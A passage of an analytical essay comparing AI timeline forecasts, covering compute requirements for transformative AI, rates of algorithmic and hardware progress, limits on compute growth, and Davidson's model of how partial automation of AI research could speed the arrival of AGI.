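GATE has no row because, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it derives its training requirement using the same method as biological anchors. In *GATE*, effective compute also sets how many "digital workers" are available for the automated tasks, so the training requirement alone would not determine its arrival date.

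Correcting for the milestones brings some rows closer together. Davidson put AGI one OOM above transformative AI, so Cotra's 10³⁴ corresponds to 10³⁵ for AGI, which matches the figure in Davidson's report. An Automated Coder should need less than AGI, though nobody has a good estimate of how much less. Crox uses the same milestone as Davidson, but his requirement is about three to four OOMs lower. Neither the choice of milestone nor the reference year can account for that gap.

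The Direct Approach gives an estimate within about one order of magnitude (OOM) of biological anchors, although it uses no biology. This agreement is weak support for either, because the Direct Approach range covers 15 OOMs and correcting the scaling-law constants lowers its worked case to about 10³² FLOP, which is Crox's figure. The estimates that start from present systems are the lowest in the table. They use more recent evidence about AI, but they extrapolate a short record over several OOMs.

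### Training runs that fell short

Some of the ranges begin below the effective compute of existing systems. If effective compute has grown twelvefold a year from Crox's 2024 figure, the largest systems of late 2026 have about 10²⁹ effective FLOP. An estimate that starts from GPT-3 and uses Epoch's growth rate is closer to 10²⁸. No training run has yet produced transformative AI, so requirements much below these values are unlikely.

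Discarding them changes the medians less than one might expect, because the distributions are wide and most of the probability lies far above any amount of compute developers have tried. Removing everything below 10²⁸ FLOP from the simplified biological mixture eliminates about a tenth of its probability and raises the median from 10³⁴ to 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A cut at 10²⁹ FLOP raises it to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

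A sharp cutoff is also too strict. Davidson's requirement assumes two to five years of experiments, but developers have been doing runs as large as today's largest for much less time. A run can also fail because of poor training data or the wrong training tasks. Cotra's gradual reduction between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP allows for this, although she set those limits in 2020.

The update in the Epoch AI model also allows for it, but includes only one year at 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the larger training runs since 2023 would raise the model's compute requirement somewhat. 1% of Davidson's published simulations reach AGI by early 2025, which did not happen, but these are too few to affect the median much.

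Crox and the AI Futures Project need no such correction, because they start from the compute of existing systems and add the remaining distance. They also use more of the evidence. When a larger system falls short of transformative AI, a forecaster who considers the failure alone can only raise the compute requirement. Crox would also ask what share of research tasks the system could do, and he would lower the requirement if that share had grown faster than Davidson's curve implies.

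## Turning orders of magnitude of compute into years

A compute requirement becomes a date only after the forecaster has chosen a growth rate for effective compute. At a steady rate, the conversion is a division:

years = OOMs still needed ÷ OOMs gained per year

Effective compute that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀ g OOMs a year. GPT-3 is a convenient starting point for requirements that assume 2020 algorithms, since it dates from that year. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ is 12.5 OOMs higher.

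The 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, is 0.56 OOMs a year and closes the distance in about 22 years. The observed 10.7-fold growth is 1.03 OOMs a year and closes it in about 12. The same division gives dates for other requirements:

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | OOMs beyond GPT-3 | Date at 3.6x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
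|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime anchor) | 4.5 | 2028 | 2024 |
| 10³² | 8.5 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 10³⁶ | 12.5 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution anchor) | 17.5 | 2051 | 2037 |

Each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute takes 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and 1.0 at the faster one. Forecasts based on the lifetime and evolution anchors are therefore 23 years apart at the slower rate but only 13 at the faster one. At the slower rate, a forecaster would have to cut the compute requirement by nearly six OOMs to move the date from 2042 to 2032.

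Cotra's own path reaches 10³⁶ in about 2050 rather than 2042, because her growth rate falls over time. According to Open Philanthropy, spending on the largest run grows by only 3% a year in her model once it reaches about $200 billion. Hardware price performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, a factor of 1.32 a year. Total growth is then a factor of 1.8 a year (1.03 × 1.32 × 1.32), or a quarter of an OOM. This slowdown is why, in Davidson's comparison, each OOM above 10³⁶ delays her date by more than each OOM below it.

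### Assumed and observed growth

The next table compares the two older models with Epoch's data. The first spending figure for Cotra is 3.6 divided by her growth rates for hardware and algorithms.

| Factor, growth per year | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | About 2.1x at first, later 1.03x | About 3x once investors react, later 1.26x | About 2.6x |
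| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | About 1.26x once investors react, then faster | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Length of training runs | No separate term | No separate term | Included in the growth of compute |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 1.3x | 3x |

In Davidson's model, investors react when AI can readily automate about 6% of economic tasks, a point he calls "wake up". Developers' share of the world's chips can then grow quickly until it reaches a cap.

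Both modellers were fairly close on spending and hardware. Their error on algorithmic progress was large, and it accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude.

The missing term for run length mattered less. Doubling the length of a run on the same chips doubles the FLOP it uses, but developers cannot keep lengthening their runs, because a long run ends with outdated chips and algorithms. If a developer fixes both at the start, and the effective compute it could assemble grows continuously at a rate r per year, the run that achieves the most by a given finishing date lasts 1/r years. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, r is ln 10.7, or about 2.4, and the best length is about five months.

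Crox's comparison uses different totals from Alexander's, about 2.5 expected and 12 observed. On the observed side, both multiply growth in physical compute by threefold algorithmic progress. Alexander gets 3.6 for physical compute by combining separate trends in spending, hardware prices and run length. Crox uses Epoch's direct measurement of training compute, which grew four- to fivefold a year. Crox noticed that Epoch's trends do not quite fit together: 2.6 times for spending and 1.35 for hardware multiply to 3.5, well short of the 4.6 that Epoch measured. Longer runs, or hardware that improved faster than 35% a year, could make up the difference. (The number 3.6 has two roles in Alexander's essay, as the expected growth in effective compute and the observed growth in physical compute.)

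Both expected growth rates include a factor of about 1.3 a year for algorithms, so they must differ on physical compute, which grows by a factor of 1.9 a year in Crox's figure and 2.8 in Alexander's. Crox used the starting settings of Davidson's online model, in which the share of world output spent on AI chips grows by 19% a year and the share of those chips used in the largest training run grows by 55%. Alexander's figure probably describes the steep early years of Cotra's spending path. Crox's total of 2.5 times a year better describes her path as a whole, which covers 12.5 OOMs in 30 years, an average of 2.6 times a year.

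Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions and no stake in either model, were more cautious still. Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs on hardware prices and spending with estimates from superforecasters who had taken part in a forecasting tournament. Cotra's model then gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, compared with 46% by 2050 under her own inputs. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave only 3.75% for 2070, so most of their scepticism did not come from their views on how fast compute would grow.

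### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra took her starting point from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which reported a 44-fold saving in compute over seven years. At that rate, the required compute halves every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would have cut costs only 11-fold over the same period, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. Cotra also cited evidence that the time programs took to solve a standard optimisation problem on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

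She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, for two reasons. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image recognition, but not on transformative AI, which did not exist yet, so they would have to improve other systems and hope the savings carried over. Transformative AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total compute requirement halved. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

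Her reasons were sensible, but the difficulty of the task turned out to matter more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on how hard the task is. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found the obvious savings on it. The most advanced AI models had much more room for improvement.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects later estimates for language models. Some researchers choose a level of capability and plot how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. Others fit an equation relating compute, capability and date to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 by adding time to DeepMind's scaling law. In their equation, D tokens of training data in year Y are equivalent to D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)) tokens in the reference year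 Y₀, where b is the rate of improvement. The equation adjusts the number of parameters in the same way.

Three estimates followed in 2025, from Scher, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That paper puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that it can compare models too far apart in capability to take the same tests. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal.

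The last column below gives the date at which effective compute would reach 10³⁶, starting from GPT-3, if physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Uncertainty range | Date for 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3x | None given | 2038 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | None given | 2036 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 2032 |
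| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x | 2032 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x | 2029 |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | 2028 |
| Scher, median estimate | 16x | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x | 2027 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and few benchmarks stay informative for long. A trend based on only a few models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

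The fitted equations have a different weakness, which is that the 2024 model assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill argued that this could distort the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because comparisons between individual models support it. For example, the small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of two to five times a year.

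The dates in the last column provide a check on the highest estimates. If algorithms had improved 16-fold a year since 2020 in the sense that counts toward Davidson's requirement, either developers would be within about a year of AGI or the requirement would be too low. More likely, these estimates partly measure something else.

### Gains that depend on scale

The identity treats algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to rebuild the historical gains from individual innovations. They removed components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the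 switch from LSTMs (an older kind of language network) to Transformers, together reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extended these curves to the compute of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers (352-fold) and DeepMind's discovery of a better balance between model size and data (3.7-fold) made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar contrast, with a gain of 10 to 50 times from the Transformer at large scale and none in training from a later refinement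 called multi-query attention.

If gains depend on scale, algorithmic efficiency is a function f(C) of physical compute C, and effective compute is C × f(C). Some of the apparently steady algorithmic progress then comes from larger training runs. A developer who trains a larger Transformer without discovering anything new can still record an efficiency gain over an LSTM of the same size. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference model matters, using a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers.

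GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so its effective compute in 2020 includes the benefit of that design. A forecaster starting from GPT-3 therefore shouldn't count the 352-fold gain again. The remaining gain is a little under tenfold by 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year since the Transformer's invention in 2017. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, that rate would delay the date for 10³⁶ from 2032 to 2037.

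The figure of 1.5 is probably too low, because it leaves out better training data and everything developers do after the initial training on text. The experiments were also tiny. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least five OOMs below the scale at which the researchers applied their results. But the objection to extrapolating a rate from 2012–2023 still holds, because the largest single gain in that period came from one design change. Gundlach and colleagues cite GATE among the forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at every level of compute.

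### What catch-up measurements leave out

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how little compute developers need to match an earlier model, but a forecaster needs to know how much more capable the largest training run will be. The two can differ because developers catching up can learn from the leader.

Distillation is the clearest case. Developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes far less compute than training on raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied and used about 3% of the compute. The saving is more than thirtyfold only if the compute used to train the original is left out. Distillation also cannot improve the most capable model much, because that model has no better one to copy. Savings from synthetic training data can be overstated in the same way when a larger model writes the data.

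Epoch AI suspects that better data, including synthetic data, explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. It is hard to believe that differences in design alone could produce such a large gain. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so data may not be the whole explanation.

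Other omissions make the estimates too low. Little public data exists on the compute used after initial training, when developers teach models to reason and complete tasks. By one estimate, the first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to those from using ten times as much compute. Training-compute estimates also leave out efficiency gains in running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

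*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep ever faster chips busy in ever larger clusters. If they succeed, the chips run at the same share of their maximum speed as before, so an outside observer sees only growth in compute. This does not bias a forecast as long as the engineers keep succeeding, because the identity counts their work under another factor.

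Threefold a year seems a reasonable central value for the progress of the largest run. It is well below most of the newer catch-up estimates, which distillation may inflate, and well above the 1.5-fold that remains after excluding the Transformer. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold includes training after the initial stage, and using it would move the arrival of 10³⁶ four years earlier.

### When growth slows

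Physical compute cannot grow several-fold a year indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2030 would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. If compute instead grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, the largest run would reach about 10²⁹ physical FLOP in 2030 and 2 × 10³⁰ in 2032. Crox estimated that energy could become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and data at around 10³⁰, and delays in moving information within data centres at around 10³¹. The calculation that gives 2032 therefore assumes that developers get past the constraints on energy, chip production and data.

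Money may run short at about the same time. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. In 2023 it spent $433 million. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. At its current growth rate, Anthropic would be spending $200 billion a year before the end of 2027 and $1 trillion a year, about 1% of world output, around the end of 2028.

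Those two amounts are roughly where Cotra slows spending growth and where Davidson caps it, but both forecasters apply the limits to a single training run. Developers spend most of their compute budgets on other things. Crox cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5, about 6% of OpenAI's total compute costs of $7 billion in 2024. At that share, a company with a $1 trillion budget would spend only $60 billion on its largest run. The total budget is therefore likely to limit developers first, although they could still enlarge the run for a while by giving it a bigger share.

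Chip supply sets a similar limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a training run that grows faster than this takes up a rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their use grew 3.6-fold a year and supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need all the world's AI compute by about 2029. Davidson's model caps the share of chips that the largest run can use. Crox found that, with the model's original settings, the run reaches this cap around 2029, and growth in physical compute then falls to about 25% a year.

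The largest training run can also stop growing while spending rises. Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's compute budget was growing quickly, so a shortage of money probably wasn't the reason. Developers had found that reinforcement learning and longer thinking gave better returns than another large increase in initial training. Someone who tracked only the training compute of the largest run would have recorded a decline in a year when models improved. The largest run could also grow suddenly if developers moved compute back into a single run, which wouldn't require new chips.

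If the growth rate changes, the conversion takes two divisions, one for each period. The next table assumes that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 until either 2026 or 2030, then grows more slowly until it reaches 10³⁶. It leaves out any speed-up from AI's contribution to research.

| Growth after the change | Total per year | Date if growth changes in 2026 | Date if growth changes in 2030 |
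|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.7x | 2032 | 2032 |
| Physical compute grows with chip supply (2.5x), algorithms 3x | 7.5x | 2033 | 2032 |
| Spending grows with the economy (1.03x), hardware 1.35x, algorithms 3x | 4.2x | 2036 | 2034 |
| Physical compute stops growing, algorithms 3x | 3x | 2039 | 2035 |
| Physical compute stops growing, algorithms 1.5x | 1.5x | 2062 | 2043 |

Limiting only physical compute delays the date by at most seven years in this example. The long delays appear only if algorithmic progress also slows, which there are two reasons to expect. Innovations that help at large scale bring no further gains if training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that researchers need large runs to discover which ideas work at that scale, because a valuable method may look ordinary or even harmful in a small model.

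People often cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that AI progress can continue without much compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it under export controls that restricted its access to the best chips, and the final run took only 2.8 million chip-hours. The model shows that good engineering can save a lot of compute, but it is weaker evidence about how a worldwide limit on compute would affect progress, because DeepSeek could draw on ideas that other developers had already tested with far larger budgets.

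Limits on growth also matter less when the assumed requirement is low. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it passes 10³² FLOP in 2028, so a limit that takes effect in 2030 would come too late to change the arrival date.

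## How AI that speeds up AI research moves the date

Unlike the growth rates in the last section, those in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model depend on what AI can do. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can automate at that level. Automation then speeds up software research, hardware research and the economy, which raises effective compute at the next step.

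### How much compute automates how much work

The calculation starts from the effective FLOP gap, the distance between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI, which Davidson puts at 4 OOMs but thinks could be anything from 1 to 8. His report for Open Philanthropy draws on several kinds of weak evidence:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two further improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs.
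- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extended far beyond the data, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. An AI would need 1 or 2 OOMs more training compute for the same step.
- If short training tasks are enough for 20% of the work but the rest requires month-long ones, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- If companies struggle to use AI for only part of a job, AI may have to be nearly able to do the whole job before it is useful, which narrows the gap.

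*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique written for Davidson, objects to how he combines these. The gap runs from the tasks easiest for AI to the hardest, so evidence about people of different intelligence gives only a lower bound. Davidson roughly averages several lower bounds when he should take the highest. The reviewer thinks the gap could exceed 8 OOMs if the hardest tasks need reinforcement learning as well as larger models. This is a good objection, and it suggests that 4 OOMs is too narrow, unless the difficulty of partial automation makes up for it.

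The model's code turns the gap into a curve by interpolating between fixed points. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, the points are:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| Starts to rise above 0% | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Davidson assumes that tasks in software and hardware research need slightly less compute than these.

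### How automation speeds up research

To combine AI and human labour, Davidson uses a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. Without equipment, it has the form

R = [f^(1−ρ) × C^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- R is the amount of research work done per year.
- f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated.
- C is AI labour, measured in human workers.
- L is human labour.
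- ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. A negative value means that neglected tasks hold back the whole.

When AI takes over a fraction f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does only as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, research work rises by a factor of 1/(1−f). With unlimited AI labour, the factor is 1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. At Davidson's best guess for ρ, this is 1/(1−f)³.

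| Share automated | Increase with just enough AI labour | Increase with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The full model adds equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold and raise world output about sixfold. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a fourfold increase in output instead. In software research, compute for experiments plays the role of equipment.

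Research work then improves algorithms according to a semi-endogenous growth equation, which in the standard form that goes back to the economist Charles Jones is

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

The semi-endogenous equation has the same form as the AI Futures Model's, with S for software efficiency and β for how quickly improvements become harder, plus an exponent λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. "Semi-endogenous" means that progress comes from research, but research effort has to keep growing to sustain a steady rate of progress. The same kind of equation applies to hardware, with FLOP per dollar in place of S.

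The ratio r = λ/β summarises the returns to research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency grows r times as fast. In Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative research spending gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Both equations also limit how good software and hardware can become.

Human investment also grows, and its effect multiplies that of automation. After "wake up", labour and equipment for hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research by 25% instead of 20%.

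### From eight years to three

For successive versions of the calculation, Davidson reports how long AI takes to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

| Version | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Toy model with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo median, mainly because of smaller gaps | 4 years |
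| Monte Carlo median if research may also be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The toy model divides 4 OOMs by an average growth rate of half an OOM a year, which gives 8 years. Growth starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year, while developers devote a rising share of the world's chips to the largest run, and falls to 0.4 when that share reaches its limit. (Davidson says the share triples each year, but his growth rate of 72% is closer to a doubling and fits the 0.7 better.) The full model adds frictions, such as the delay between designing better chips and producing them, which lengthen the transition to 12 years.

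Automation then makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast, which Davidson explains with another toy calculation. Let x be the share of tasks that AI has not automated, and suppose progress speeds up by a factor of 1/x. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time at constant speed but 0.8²/2, or 0.32, units with the speed-up, a ratio of 2.5.

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis rejects combinations of inputs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This usually rules out a low requirement combined with a wide gap, so the median gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

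### Why a wider gap brings AGI forward

If the compute required for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute. For example, if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude lowers the compute needed for 20% automation from 10³² to 10²⁹ FLOP. AI therefore starts helping with research earlier, and helps over a larger range of compute before AGI.

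In an extension of Davidson's toy calculation, developers are 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute short of AGI, and effective compute would grow by half an OOM a year without help from AI. If each OOM automates the same additional share of tasks, the speed-up from AI halves the time needed to go from no automation to full automation.

| Effective FLOP gap | Time until AGI | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
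|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 23 years | Depends on the gap |
| 1 OOM | 22 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 OOMs | 18 years | 3.2 years |
| 7 OOMs | 14 years | 5.6 years |

Narrowing the gap from 7 to 4 orders of magnitude shortens the transition by 2.4 years but delays AGI by nearly four years. Davidson found a similar trade-off in the full model, where shortening the transition by two years delays full automation by about three years.

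A critic who examined the code doubted that this relationship holds outside the model, because the same obstacles that widen the gap could make automated research less useful. When the critic raised the gap to 7 orders of magnitude, lowered ρ to −1.25 and removed the option of using extra compute to run AI for longer, AGI arrived later than in the best-guess run. At that value of ρ, automating half of all research tasks speeds up research at most 3.5-fold, instead of eightfold.

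The critic also found that the code stretches the whole curve when the gap widens, including the part below 20%. Raising the requirement to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to 7 OOMs leaves the compute for 20% automation unchanged, yet AI automates its first 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner. It's hard to see why making the final tasks harder to automate should speed up the easiest ones. A wider gap does bring AGI forward if nothing else changes, but part of the effect comes from how Davidson drew the curve.

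### What separates 2043 from 2053

With a slightly adjusted version of Cotra's distribution for the requirement, the model's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Davidson gives for biological anchors. He attributes the difference to three changes, including automation by AI systems that fall short of AGI, which moves the date about six years earlier, and faster growth in spending, which moves it about two years earlier.

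The remaining change, which shifts the date by about five years, is the use of spare compute to run AI for longer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. In Davidson's example, developers train an AI with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI needs, but have enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs. By running the weaker AI for longer, they might still get the output of a billion AGIs. In the reviewer's own analysis, running AI for longer could replace at most about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is consistent with the 1 to 3 that Davidson expects.

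The three effects add up to 13 years, more than the ten-year gap between 2043 and 2053. One reason is that Davidson's model also has features that delay AGI relative to Cotra's. The estimates of the three effects also appear to come from best-guess runs, while 2043 and 2053 are medians over many possible requirements. In the best-guess comparison, Cotra's date is 2050 and Davidson's is 2044, apparently before he included the extra running time. Subtracting five years for the extra running time gives about 2039, close to the 2040 that some writers quote for his model.

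The effects also depend on each other. Higher spending makes AI capable of research sooner, so automation has more time to speed up progress. Longer running times lower the training compute needed for full automation, which removes the period when automation would have helped most. Spending is itself partly a result of AI progress, because investors react to what AI can do and automation makes the economy richer.

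One could separate the contributions of the three changes by running the model with all eight combinations of them and averaging what each change adds, but the published estimates don't allow this. Scaling those estimates down proportionally so they add up to ten years would assign about four and a half years to automation, so it is reasonable to attribute roughly half of the difference to feedback in the strict sense.

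### Early signs of partial automation

The feedback moves the date only if AI becomes useful for research well before it can do everything. By 2026 there was direct evidence on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

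Crox's rule of thumb is that AI that does 1% of a well-paid researcher's work is worth about $500 a month. By that rule, spending $600 per working day would correspond to about a quarter of the work. But a company that runs its own models may spend freely on them, and spending doesn't measure how much the research improved.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other measures. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4 times. Favaro and Clark report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

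Davidson's production function can convert a productivity gain into the share of research tasks automated. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times corresponds to automating 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on how much AI labour is available. METR's lower estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 times corresponds to 1% to 17%. In Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis, the median date for automating 20% of research tasks was late 2036.

If the surveys are even roughly right, partial automation is arriving about a decade ahead of that median. It also came at less compute than Davidson's best-guess curve implies. On that curve, AI begins to automate tasks at 10³⁰ effective FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest systems of 2026 had roughly 10²⁹ to 10³⁰. Either AGI needs less compute than Davidson thought or the gap is wider than he thought, and both would make AGI arrive sooner.

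However, these gains may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, and cites several experts who think AI contributes to research only by picking the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such progress could stall. Suppose training depends on two algorithms that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that algorithm's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double.

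In tests, AI models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but failed most complex debugging problems. AI could become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would bring forward the automation of AI research more than it would bring forward AGI as Davidson defines it.

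Delays in adoption could also weaken the feedback. The reviewer pointed out that software progress can't speed up without limit if each improvement takes a fixed minimum time to put into use. Davidson's model also assumes that people move immediately to tasks AI can't do. Davidson replied that delays in moving workers would matter more in the wider economy than in AI research, where he doesn't expect AI to take over a whole job as it might with truck drivers. OpenAI's rapid adoption of coding agents supports his reply. He conceded a larger weakness, that the model doesn't represent companies' incentives to invest.

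### Bottlenecks in people and compute

Until AI can do every research task, progress on the rest will depend on people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient AI, which does more work on the tasks AI can already do, from more capable AI, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In Davidson's function, once AI labour is plentiful, adding more barely increases research work, but reducing the human share by 1% increases it by about 3%. Research can therefore accelerate even while some tasks still need people, if AI keeps taking over those tasks quickly enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from indirect evidence.

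Automated AI research still requires experiments. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model, and the rest went to final training runs.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well labour can replace compute. At 1 or above, enough researchers could make up for any shortage of compute, but below 1 they could not. If compute accounts for half the cost of research, unlimited labour with no extra compute would increase research output at most about 500-fold at an elasticity of 0.9, fourfold at two thirds and twofold at 0.5.

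*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in the paper's baseline model but complements in a version that accounts for the size of the most advanced AI models. In that second version, a shortage of compute would hold research back.

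We can't tell from the data which version is right, but there is a good reason to take the second seriously. Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of some innovations becomes visible only at large scale. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a fixed amount of compute is enough for fewer and fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Such a survey would be cheap, and we might learn more from it than from another model fitted to data from the same few companies.

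A strict bottleneck matters most for a software-only explosion, in which AI improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's date for AGI depends on it less because his model allows years for hardware to improve and for a growing economy to pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips, so compute for experiments can grow as AI labour expands. But if chip growth slowed sharply before AGI, the elasticity would matter for Davidson's date too.

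### Diminishing returns and the threshold for acceleration

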